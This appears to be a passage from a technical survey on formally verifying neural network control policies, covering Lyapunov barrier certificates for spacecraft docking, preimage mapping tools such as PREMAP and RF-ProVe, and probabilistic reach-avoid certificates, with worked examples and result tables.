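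A fourth attempt got further by using k-induction, which proves a property of any k consecutive steps, whatever state they start from. Mandal and colleagues divided the state space into 71 regions, covering positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. For each region, they found a k between 1 and 12 such that either |x| + |y| or the corresponding sum for the velocity is smaller after k steps. This took a median of 1.76 seconds per region and at most 72 minutes.

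This property implies that the deputy eventually moves towards the chief, but not that it arrives. A spacecraft on an elliptical path around the chief, slowing down on the way out and speeding up on the way back, could satisfy the property forever. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that docking requires a second property, which they leave to future work.

### What a Lyapunov barrier certificate has to satisfy

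The successful proofs are in a companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). A barrier function separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and a Lyapunov function decreases as the system approaches its target. A Lyapunov barrier certificate V does both. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must meet three conditions:

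- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.
- V(x) − V(next state) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V must also have a lower bound m. Safe arrival then follows in four steps:

1. The system starts with V ≤ β. Unsafe states have V ≥ α, which is larger, so the starting state is safe.
2. If the system is not yet in the goal, V falls by at least ε. The next state therefore also has V ≤ β, so it is safe too, and the decrease condition applies again.
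3. After t steps outside the goal, V is at most β − tε.
4. V cannot fall below m, so the system reaches the goal after at most (β − m)/ε steps.

The earlier loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), starts between 0.8 and 1.2. Let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1, the unsafe set be |x| ≥ 2, and V(x) = |x|. Then β = 1.2, α = 2 and m = 0. Outside the goal, V falls by more than 0.05 per step, so ε = 0.05 works. The proof guarantees arrival within 24 steps, although the slowest start needs only four.

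The time bound for docking is far looser. Mandal and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁷ and β = 1, so even a certificate that never fell below zero would only guarantee docking within ten million steps. The proof is useful for showing that the deputy docks, but not for estimating when. It also doesn't cover what happens after docking, because none of the conditions restricts the steps that follow a goal state.

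### Training against the verifier's counterexamples

Mandal and colleagues represent V by a second neural network, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and train it together with the policy:

1. Train an initial policy by reinforcement learning.
2. Train the policy and V on sampled states until none of the samples violates a condition.
3. Use Marabou, a sound and complete network verifier, to search the whole state space for a violation. If there is none, the proof is finished.
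4. Otherwise, add the violating state and some states near it to the training data, and return to step 2.

Training on both the state that Marabou found and nearby states makes the networks less likely to correct only that one state. Training aims for a decrease of 10⁻⁴ per step, while Marabou checks only for 10⁻⁷, which leaves a margin for states between the samples.

A counterexample in this loop is a state that violates a condition on V, but the spacecraft may still dock safely from it. Suppose V(x) = |x − 0.3| for the halving loop. The state 0.4 moves to 0.2 and V stays at 0.1, so the decrease condition fails. The halving loop is still safe, so only V needs to change.

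Marabou handles piecewise-linear functions, but the speed limit depends on the lengths of two vectors, which are not piecewise linear. Mandal and colleagues replace each length with piecewise-linear bounds accurate to about 0.003 percent. This makes the unsafe region slightly larger, so a proof for the new limit also holds for the original one.

### Filtering and combining certificates

The plain version of this loop rarely succeeded. Mandal and colleagues improved it by filtering, which fixes V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region and uses the network's values everywhere else. With α just above 1, the unsafe condition holds by construction, so training and verification can ignore it. Filtering also makes the last step of an approach easier to certify. Without it, an untrained network may give goal states high values, so that V appears to rise as the spacecraft docks.

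They compared the two versions on squares of starting positions centred on the chief, with the deputy at rest. Leaving the square by more than a metre counted as unsafe. Each version had five trials per square and 12 hours per trial.

| Starts within | Plain: successes | Filtered: successes | Filtered: mean time of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
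| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | none |

For larger squares, they combined several filtered certificates, each with its own policy. The innermost policy takes the deputy from a small square to the dock. The next one starts from a larger square and only has to reach the region where the innermost certificate is at most β. From there, the innermost proof applies. A rule switches policies whenever the deputy enters the next region, whereas Wu and colleagues' table selects one policy for the whole run. Each stage takes finitely many steps and avoids the unsafe states, so the whole run does too.

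| Starts within | Starting squares of earlier stages | Fastest total time | Mean total time | Successes, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 2.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 4 m | 3 m | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 7 m | 3, 5 m | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | 3, 5, 7, 9 m | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The times are somewhat optimistic because each total includes only the fastest successful run of every earlier stage. Reaching 11 metres in 5.7 hours therefore requires running five trials of each stage in parallel. The last three combinations also begin with a single 3-metre certificate, and training that certificate failed in three of five trials. Even so, combining certificates extends the method beyond 3 metres, where no single certificate succeeded.

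The final guarantee is that the deputy docks from any position in a square with sides of 22 metres, without breaking the speed limit at any step. But in the original benchmark the deputy starts up to 150 metres away, and the square covers less than 1 percent of the area of those starting positions. The proof also assumes the linear model of orbital motion and exact knowledge of the state.

### Certifying only a region of attraction

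Mandal and colleagues choose the starting set and try to certify all of it. A less demanding approach is to certify as many starting states as possible and accept whatever region results. The usual target is the region of attraction of an equilibrium, the set of all states from which the system converges to that equilibrium. If a function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory in a set that trajectories cannot leave, the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

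The certified set can be much smaller than the true region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, enlarge it with a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a × ∫ ‖state at time t‖ᵖ dt),

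where the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. On a trajectory that converges quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to zero from every start strictly between −1 and 1. It stays still at −1 and 1, and beyond them it moves further from zero. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²) between −1 and 1. W is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, and it reaches 1 at x = 1. A network trained to approximate W can therefore show where the boundary of the convergence region lies.

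Li and colleagues use this in the first of two training stages. They sample states on both sides of the current estimate of the boundary and regularly enlarge the training area to include the states that converging trajectories pass through. The second stage searches for states where the certificate fails to decrease and trains on them. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, training with only the first stage produced policies whose sampled trajectories all converged, but none of the policies passed formal verification. Training with only the second stage failed completely.

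The trained V is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, so the decrease condition fails close to it. Li and colleagues therefore check this condition only where V is between c₁ and c₂, and check that trajectories with V ≤ c₂ cannot leave the training area. These checks prove that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. They do not prove convergence to the equilibrium, but the difference rarely matters in practice if the smaller set is tiny.

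The next table compares average volumes with those of the best earlier method for each system. The earlier methods use discrete-time versions of the systems.

| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | Li and colleagues' volume | Ratio | Check of the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | 2.3 | proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | proof |
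| Pendulum, high torque | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | 6.0 | proof |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | 330 | proof |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | 149,000 | search for counterexamples |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.17 billion | none | sampled trajectories |

Li and colleagues claim volumes 5 to 150,000 times larger than before. The upper figure is for the two-dimensional quadrotor, for which they did not prove convergence but ran a search that found no counterexample. Among the systems with a proof, the ratio ranges from 2.3 to 330. Volume ratios also grow quickly with the number of state variables, so a factor of 149,000 with six state variables corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each direction.

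For the three-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches often still found states where V did not decrease, so the region is not certified. However, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, which is fairly good evidence that the policy works.

α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds to verify each two-variable system, while the older solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. The cart took α,β-CROWN 21 hours. For the two-dimensional quadrotor, 58 hours were enough only for a smaller claim. The verifier proved that V decreases in a band just above V = 0.2, which makes the set V ≤ 0.2 invariant. The quadrotor therefore stays in that set forever, but may never settle at the equilibrium.

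### Requiring a decrease over several steps

Some good policies move away from their target before they approach it. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth before it can stand upright, so it is hard to find a function that falls at every step. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of the next M values be lower than the current one:

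(1/M) × (σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x₀).

The weights σ must be nonnegative and average at least 1. For M = 1 and σ₁ = 1, the condition reduces to the ordinary decrease condition.

In this example, a system with two state variables moves from (p, q) to (0.5q, 1.5p), and V = |p| + |q|. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the left side of the condition is 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂). The values starting from (8, 0) are as follows.

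| Step | State | V | Weighted average of the next two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 0) | 8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | (0, 12) | 12 | 8.4 |
| 2 | (6, 0) | 6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | (0, 9) | 9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | (4.5, 0) | 4.5 | 4.05 |

V rises at every second step, so it is not an ordinary Lyapunov function. The two-step condition holds in every row and for all other nonzero states of this system.

The condition proves stability because the weighted average of the next M values can be below V(x₀) only if at least one of those values is. Jumping from each state to such a lower one gives a falling sequence, here 8, 6, 4.5 and so on. If the condition requires a fixed percentage decrease, as in Long and colleagues' verified examples, this sequence goes to zero. The values between the jumps also go to zero, because the first weight limits how far V can rise in one step. Here 0.2V(x₁) must be less than V(x₀), so V can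 grow at most fivefold.

The same example also yields an ordinary certificate. Adding 0.8 times the next value of V to the current one gives sums of 17.6, 16.8, 13.2 and 12.6, which fall at every step. Long and colleagues propose a similar sum, but their formula requires a factor below 0.2. With a factor of 0.1, the sum rises from 9.2 to 12.6 at the first step, so the formula is wrong as printed, though their main stability argument doesn't depend on it.

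Stability alone does not guarantee that the states between jumps are safe. With an ordinary certificate, the set V ≤ 8 would be invariant, but here the system starts at V = 8 and reaches V = 12 before it returns to the set. If there were an obstacle at (0, 12), the system would hit it, and the stability proof would still be valid. A safety proof must also show that all of the next M states avoid the unsafe set. Long and colleagues check that every intermediate state stays inside the box of states they analyse. If that box contains no unsafe states, the policy is safe as well as stable.

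They trained policies with one-, two- and three-step conditions and verified them with α,β-CROWN.

| System | Certified volume, M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| 2D quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The three-step region is more than twice as large for the pendulum, but only about 10 percent larger for the other two systems. Verification takes longer because the verifier has to bound several future states, so the extra steps are most worthwhile for systems like the pendulum.

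Long and colleagues also applied the idea to already trained reinforcement learning policies, with M = 15 for a pendulum and M = 20 for a cart that swings up a pole. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for the pendulum and all one million for the cart. These results do not certify the policies, because the researchers did not formally verify the condition and left out a small ball around the target.

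### When no certificate turns up

Failure to find a certificate does not show that a policy is unsafe. In principle, every policy that safely reaches its goal within N steps has one. Let V be the number of steps still needed for states that lead safely to the goal within N steps, and N + 1 for all other states. This V meets all three conditions with β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1. But it may be too complicated for a network with 60 neurons to represent, or for a verifier to check.

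For docking starts within 2 metres, plain training found no certificate, while filtered training found one in every trial. A filtered certificate meets the same three conditions, so suitable pairs of policy and certificate existed, but plain training failed to find them.

Long and colleagues give an example in which the policy stays fixed. The system is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u, and the policy minimises a cost in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later steps. The loop is stable whenever γ is above 1/3. A standard method for constructing a one-step certificate works only above 0.809, and a two-step version lowers this limit to 0.623. At γ = 0.5, both methods fail, but the policy still shrinks x by 28 percent at every step, so the simple function V(x) = x² proves that the loop is stable.

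## Measuring the unsafe part of the input space: aircraft advisories and simulated control tasks

A certificate is hard to find because it covers the whole closed loop. It is easier to examine the policy alone and map the inputs for which it chooses an unacceptable action. A counterexample doesn't provide such a map, because the verifier returns a single bad input whether the policy fails on a tiny region of the input space or on half of it.

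Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *PREMAP* from CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to find that a policy violates a requirement on its action somewhere in a given box of inputs. Despite this failure, their own tool, PREMAP, took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes in which the policy provably meets the requirement. These contain about 94.9 percent of the inputs in the box that meet the requirement.

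The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. If the outputs are the unacceptable actions, the preimage is the unsafe part of the input space, and the fraction of that space it occupies is the violation rate.

### Why counting is harder than finding one bad input

A verifier can show that a policy can fail by finding one bad input, but to measure the violation rate exactly it must account for all of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that this exact measurement is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, whereas problems in NP involve only deciding whether one exists, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in #P.

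The proof converts each logical formula of a standard type into a ReLU network whose bad inputs correspond one to one to the assignments that make the formula true. Any fast method for counting bad inputs would therefore also count these assignments quickly, and hardly anyone expects such a method to exist. Listing the bad inputs is at least as hard as counting them, because anyone with the full list can count it. The proof assumes that inputs have a fixed number of decimal places, so that there are finitely many to count.

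The exact method recursively splits the input space into boxes. For each box, a complete verifier checks whether it contains any bad inputs and whether it contains any good ones. If the box contains only one kind, the algorithm stops splitting it. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box and repeats both checks on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, the method found 8,951 bad inputs out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7 percent.

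The undecided boxes all lie along the boundary between good and bad inputs. Suppose this boundary runs diagonally through the input space. After every side has been halved ten times, the boundary passes through about a thousand boxes with two inputs and more than a billion with four. In both cases the undecided boxes fill well under one percent of the volume. Most of the work therefore goes into a thin strip, and a method that leaves it undecided can save a lot of time.

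Exact counting took three to four hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

### Estimating the rate without a map

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, follows a single path through the tree of boxes. It splits each box so that half the sampled bad inputs fall on each side, then keeps one side at random. When the box is small enough, it counts the bad inputs in it exactly and multiplies that count by 2ˢ, where s is the number of splits.

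A bad input remains after s random choices with probability 2⁻ˢ, so on average this estimate equals the true count, even if the splits are uneven. To get a lower bound, CountingProVe divides the estimate by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, the result of one run is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The method takes the smallest result of t runs, which is too high only if every run's result is. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability of this is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent. Counting good inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Either bound can fail, so both hold with probability at least 98.4 percent, slightly less than the 99 percent that Marzari and colleagues state.

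Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 34 violate the requirement that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. For five of these, the method took about four hours each to compute an interval for the violation rate, such as 0.74 to 3.43 percent or 2.35 to 5.22 percent. All five intervals overlap, so they don't show which of the five networks is safest, though picking the safest network is one proposed use of violation rates.

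Plain random sampling does much better here. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) tested a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found a violation rate of 0.75 percent for one of the five networks. With that many samples, the usual margin of error is about 0.02 percentage points. Estimating the rate therefore takes much less computation than finding where the bad inputs are.

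### Proving where an action occurs

PREMAP finds these places with the linear bounds of CROWN. For example, suppose a policy has one input x between −1 and 1 and chooses an action whenever the score g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) is at least zero. The preimage of this action is every x from −1 to 0.5. CROWN bounds ReLU(x) from above by the line (x + 1)/2, so g(x) is at least −x/2, which is nonnegative up to x = 0. This proves the policy chooses the action for every x from −1 to 0, which is two thirds of the true preimage.

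A lower line for the neuron gives a bound in the other direction. Since ReLU(x) is at least x, the score is at most 0.5 − x, so the policy never chooses the action when x is above 0.5. PREMAP can thus compute an inner approximation, which contains only inputs from the preimage, or an outer approximation, which contains all of them. Splitting the box at zero makes the neuron linear on each side, so the inner approximation becomes exact too.

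When there are several conditions on the output, each gives one linear inequality, and together these define a polytope. PREMAP repeatedly splits the box where the approximation seems worst. It uses random samples to choose that box, but computes the polytopes from sound bounds. An inner approximation that covers 90 percent of the preimage therefore gives a weakened but fully proven guarantee, which applies to fewer inputs but holds for all of them.

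### What a clean sample supports

ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, replaces the bounds with samples. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box. If all of them are good, it classes the box as safe, and if all are bad, as unsafe. It splits mixed boxes until they reach a minimum size and leaves the smallest ones undecided.

Unlike a relaxed verifier, sampling underestimates the range of a network's outputs, so ε-ProVe may accept a box that contains unsafe inputs. The method is therefore not sound, but one can limit how much of an accepted box is unsafe.

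Suppose a fraction e of the box's volume is unsafe. A uniformly random input is then good with probability 1 − e, and n independent inputs are all good with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is at most δ if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e).

For e = 0.001 and δ = 0.001, the right side is 6,904.3, so 6,905 samples, all of them safe, are enough to claim with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the box is unsafe. At the same confidence, a bound of 0.5 percent takes 1,379 samples and a bound of 0.01 percent takes 69,075. The main attraction of sampling is that these numbers don't depend on the size of the network or how many inputs it has. However, no finite number of samples can show that the whole box is safe.

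The 99.9 percent means that a box that is more than 0.1 percent unsafe has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a particular box that passed is within the 0.1 percent limit. If nearly all the boxes tested exceeded that limit, many of those that passed could exceed it too.

This matters when a tool tests thousands of boxes. With m tests, the probability that at least one bad box passes is at most m times δ. For 1,000 tests at δ = 0.001, that bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Using δ/m for each box fixes this and takes relatively few extra samples, because n depends on the logarithm of δ. For e = 0.005 and 10,000 boxes, n rises from 1,379 to 3,216 per box, and the 99.9 percent confidence then applies to all the boxes together. ε-ProVe uses 3,500 samples per box.

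### Choosing the boxes first and sampling afterwards

The bound also requires that the samples were not used to choose the box. RF-ProVe, introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), therefore checks its boxes with new samples. It first runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe picks those in which every training sample leads to the desired output. It then draws 1,379 new samples in each of these boxes and keeps the box only if they all lead to the desired output too.

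When Marzari and colleagues left out the new samples, about 3.5 percent of the returned volume was wrong on two of three tasks, compared with 0.3 percent for the full method. The trees had selected boxes because their samples happened to be clean, so those samples were poor evidence about the rest of the box. The full method still has this problem to a small degree, because it accepts a box without new samples if the box already contains 1,379 clean training samples.

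RF-ProVe's stated 99.9 percent guarantee applies only to each box separately, because the formula for n doesn't correct for the number of boxes. If the forest produces 32,000 candidate boxes, the largest number considered in the paper, a joint guarantee would take 3,448 samples per box.

The boxes may also overlap, and a limit of 0.5 percent on each box doesn't guarantee the same limit on their union. For example, if one box runs from 0 to 1 and is unsafe up to 0.005, and another runs from 0.005 to 1.005 and is unsafe above 1, each is 0.5 percent unsafe, but their union is almost 1 percent unsafe. Neither problem seems to have had much effect in the experiments, where the measured errors stayed below 0.5 percent.

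### Four tools on four tasks

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these methods on four tasks. VCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, has the smallest networks, nine of them with 21 hidden neurons each. In LunarLander, the policy lands a spacecraft on a pad. In Dubins rejoin, it steers an aircraft back to its place near a lead aircraft. Both of these policies take eight inputs, and the Dubins network is the largest in the comparison, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

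The next table also lists the number of regions reported in the RF-ProVe paper. Coverage is the share of the preimage that a tool found, and error is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the preimage. The target coverage was 90 percent for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75 percent for the other two.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
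| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
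| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, ε-ProVe is almost 10,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but most of that gain doesn't come from sampling. PREMAP is already about 500 times as fast as exact enumeration because it leaves out the last tenth of the preimage, and everything it returns is still proved. Giving up the proof as well makes ε-ProVe another 20 times as fast. For a network this small, it seems worth waiting PREMAP's 12.8 seconds for a proof.

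The case for sampling is stronger on Dubins rejoin, where only RF-ProVe reached the target. ε-ProVe had memory problems after producing thousands of small boxes. PREMAP probably stopped because it reached its split limit, since Zhang and colleagues allow 1,000 iterations and each one adds a polytope. If so, more time would have raised its coverage. RF-ProVe isn't always the faster of the two sampling methods, but it consistently needs fewer boxes, which makes the result easier to inspect.

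The coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 random inputs, so 90.08 percent is not clearly above the 90 percent target. A theorem for ε-ProVe guarantees a minimum coverage only if e is smaller than the volume of the smallest allowed box. With eight inputs and e = 0.005, that box would have to span more than half the range of every input. The theorem's formula also gives a useful figure only if the region consists of boxes at least three times as wide as the smallest allowed box, which is impossible here.

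### The inputs that are not on the list

In the original experiments, the tools mapped the inputs that lead to one chosen action, which was "clear of conflict" for VCAS, "push left" for CartPole and "fire main engine" for LunarLander. The survey describes the coverage column as coverage of the unsafe inputs, but firing the engine is the right thing to do in a fast descent. The table therefore shows how well the tools can map a decision, not how unsafe the policies are.

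The map's usefulness depends on whether it lists safe or unsafe inputs. Suppose 5 percent of all inputs are unsafe and a tool lists 90 percent of the unsafe ones. Avoiding every listed input cuts the violation rate by about nine tenths, but 0.5 percent of the original inputs are still unsafe and unlisted. The operator cannot tell these from the safe inputs around them, so no unlisted input is guaranteed to be safe.

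An inner approximation of the safe inputs avoids this, because the operator can treat everything outside it as suspect, for example by handing over to a backup controller. The missing 10 percent then only makes the system more cautious. The error column matters more here, because a wrong entry is an unsafe input listed as safe, whereas a wrong entry in a list of unsafe inputs only causes a false alarm.

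PREMAP can also compute an outer approximation of the unsafe inputs, which proves that every input outside it is safe. Zhang and colleagues computed outer approximations for the chosen actions in the three control tasks, with volumes about 25 percent larger than the true preimages. On Dubins rejoin, the outer approximation took 42 seconds and used 43 polytopes, while an inner approximation with 75 percent coverage took 590 seconds and used 677. The outer approximation was also more useful for someone who wants to avoid all unsafe inputs.

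PREMAP can prove an upper limit on a policy's violation rate without determining the exact rate. In one LunarLander scenario, where the craft is descending rapidly and should fire its main engine, PREMAP proved in about seven minutes that the policy does so for at least 90 percent of the inputs. The policy may also act correctly on some or all of the remaining inputs, but another calculation would be needed to find out.

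### Volume, probability and whole trajectories

Marzari and colleagues suggest interpreting the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action. This is correct if the inputs are uniformly distributed over the box, but a policy's own actions determine which states it encounters. A tiny unsafe region could lie on the only route to the goal, so the system would enter it on every trip. The system may also never reach a large unsafe region.

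With eight inputs, a region can be small in volume but still wide. RF-ProVe's limit of 0.5 percent for a single box in LunarLander or Dubins rejoin would allow an unsafe region half as wide as the box in every direction.

If no part of the box is more than c times as likely as under a uniform distribution, the probability of an unsafe input is at most c times e. With e = 0.005 and c = 50, the limit is 25 percent. Drawing the test samples from recorded operation would remove the need for c, but the result would then hold only as long as the system kept operating the same way.

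Even a correct probability of an unsafe action at a single step does not determine how often whole runs fail. If each of 50 steps had an independent 0.1 percent chance of an unsafe action, about 4.9 percent of runs would contain at least one. But successive states are closely related, so a policy that takes an unsafe action may well repeat it at the next step, which would concentrate unsafe actions in fewer runs. A single unsafe action may also be harmless if the policy corrects it in time. Estimating how often whole runs fail requires sampling trajectories, so the estimate also depends on the model of the plant.

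A violation rate of zero does not guarantee that aircraft will avoid collisions either. For one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found no violations of the "clear of conflict" requirement in the tested domain, and a conventional verifier, VeriNet, confirmed the result. Yet that network is one of the 45 that together steer aircraft into the collisions Bak and Tran found.

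## Bounding the probability of failure: noisy systems and sampled trajectories

Bounding the probability that a whole run fails requires analyzing the closed loop, and the meaning of the bound depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose a drone crashes in 1 percent of its flights. Gusts of wind may cause the crashes, with the same 1 percent risk from every starting state. Or the air may be still, and the drone may always crash from 1 percent of starting states and never from the rest. A guarantee about gusts can hold for every starting state, while a guarantee about randomly chosen starting states is an average over them. If that second guarantee comes from simulations, there is also a small chance that the simulated starts were unrepresentative.

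### A certificate that only has to fall on average

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, prove guarantees about random disturbances. Their closed loop is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), policy(x(t)), w(t)),

where w(t) is fresh random noise at every step, with a known distribution. The specification is reach-avoid with a threshold ρ: from every starting state, the system must reach the goal without entering the unsafe set first, with probability at least ρ. There is no time limit.

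The certificates for spacecraft docking had to fall at every step. Under noise this is usually impossible, because an unlucky gust can push the value up. A reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM, therefore only has to fall on average. It is a continuous function V that is never negative and that meets three conditions for some ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state x.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every unsafe state x.
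- For every state x outside the goal with V(x) < 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

For a threshold of 95 percent, V must be at least 1/0.05 = 20 on the unsafe states. To see why this limits failures to 5 percent, follow each run until it enters the goal or V reaches 20:

1. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so its average at the end of the runs is at most 1.
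2. Let p be the probability that a run ends because V reached 20. These runs contribute at least 20p to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 5 percent.
3. Every step lowers the average by at least ε, and V cannot fall below zero, so a run takes at most 1/ε steps on average. The probability that it goes on forever is zero.
4. At least 95 percent of runs therefore reach the goal. They met no unsafe state on the way, because V would have been at least 20 there.

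The same argument applies to a gambler who starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 euros is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose the state x starts at 1, and at each step it halves with probability 3/4 and doubles with probability 1/4. The goal is x ≤ 1/8, and x ≥ 20 is unsafe. With V(x) = x, the expected next value is 0.75 × 0.5x + 0.25 × 2x = 0.875x, so V is a RASM and proves a success probability of at least 95 percent. The true probability is about 99.6 percent. A steeper function, V(x) = x^1.5, gives a tighter bound. It also falls on average and is at least 89 on the unsafe states, which proves a success probability of at least 98.9 percent. A certified probability is only a lower bound, so it may miss a required threshold even when the policy meets it.

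### What the logarithm changes

Badings and colleagues represent V by a neural network and check it on a grid of cells. At the centre of each cell, they compute an upper bound on the expected next value. To cover the rest of the cell, they add the cell's size times a constant K, which limits how fast the next value can change with the state. K grows with the steepness of V, f and the policy. The check is sound but incomplete, so it is a relaxed verifier, and it needs very small cells when V is steep.

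High thresholds require a steep V, because V must rise from 1 on the starting states to 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train a logarithmic RASM, which is at most 0 on the starting states and at least ln(1/(1 − ρ)) on the unsafe ones. If the two sets are one unit apart, the minimum steepness is as follows:

| Threshold | Ordinary RASM | Logarithmic RASM |
|---|---|---|
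| 95% | 19 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.9 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The guarantee stays the same, because e^V is an ordinary RASM whenever V is a logarithmic one. The price is a stricter condition on the average:

ln E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

Suppose V is 2 and moves to 0 or 3 with equal probability. Its average falls to 1.5, but the left side of the condition is ln((1 + e³)/2), or about 2.36, so the condition fails. The exponential gives large upward jumps the weight they had in the ordinary RASM.

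In practice the benefit is much larger than the drawback. In one numerical example with a threshold of 99.99 percent, the logarithmic form allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each direction, so a system with two state variables needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells.

Badings and colleagues also compute a better bound on how steep a network can be. For the network ReLU(4a − b) + 2 × ReLU(b − a), the usual method multiplies the largest total effect of one input on the hidden neurons, 4 + 1 = 5, by the largest output weight, 2, and gets 10. But the weight of 2 applies only to the second neuron, so the effect of a is at most 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. They improve the bound further by using the fact that ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|. Without the ReLUs, the network would compute 2a + b, which has a steepness of 2. Averaging 2 and 6 gives 4, which is exact here.

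### Thresholds and running times

Training starts from a policy that reinforcement learning produced in under 30 seconds, and adjusts the policy and V together. If V breaks a condition at the centre of a cell, that state becomes a counterexample for further training. If V meets the condition there but the allowance for the rest of the cell is too large, the verifier splits the cell. The policy and V networks each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

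Badings and colleagues ran each setting ten times, for up to 30 minutes per run, and counted the setting as a success if no more than two runs timed out. They tried seven thresholds between 80 and 99.9999 percent. The table gives the highest threshold that succeeded and the average time for four tasks with two state variables.

| Task | Neither change | Better steepness bound only | Logarithm only | Both |
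|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9%, 699 s | 99.99%, 545 s | 99.9999%, 51 s | 99.9999%, 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99%, 668 s | 99.9999%, 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80%, 721 s | 90%, 191 s | 99.9999%, 218 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
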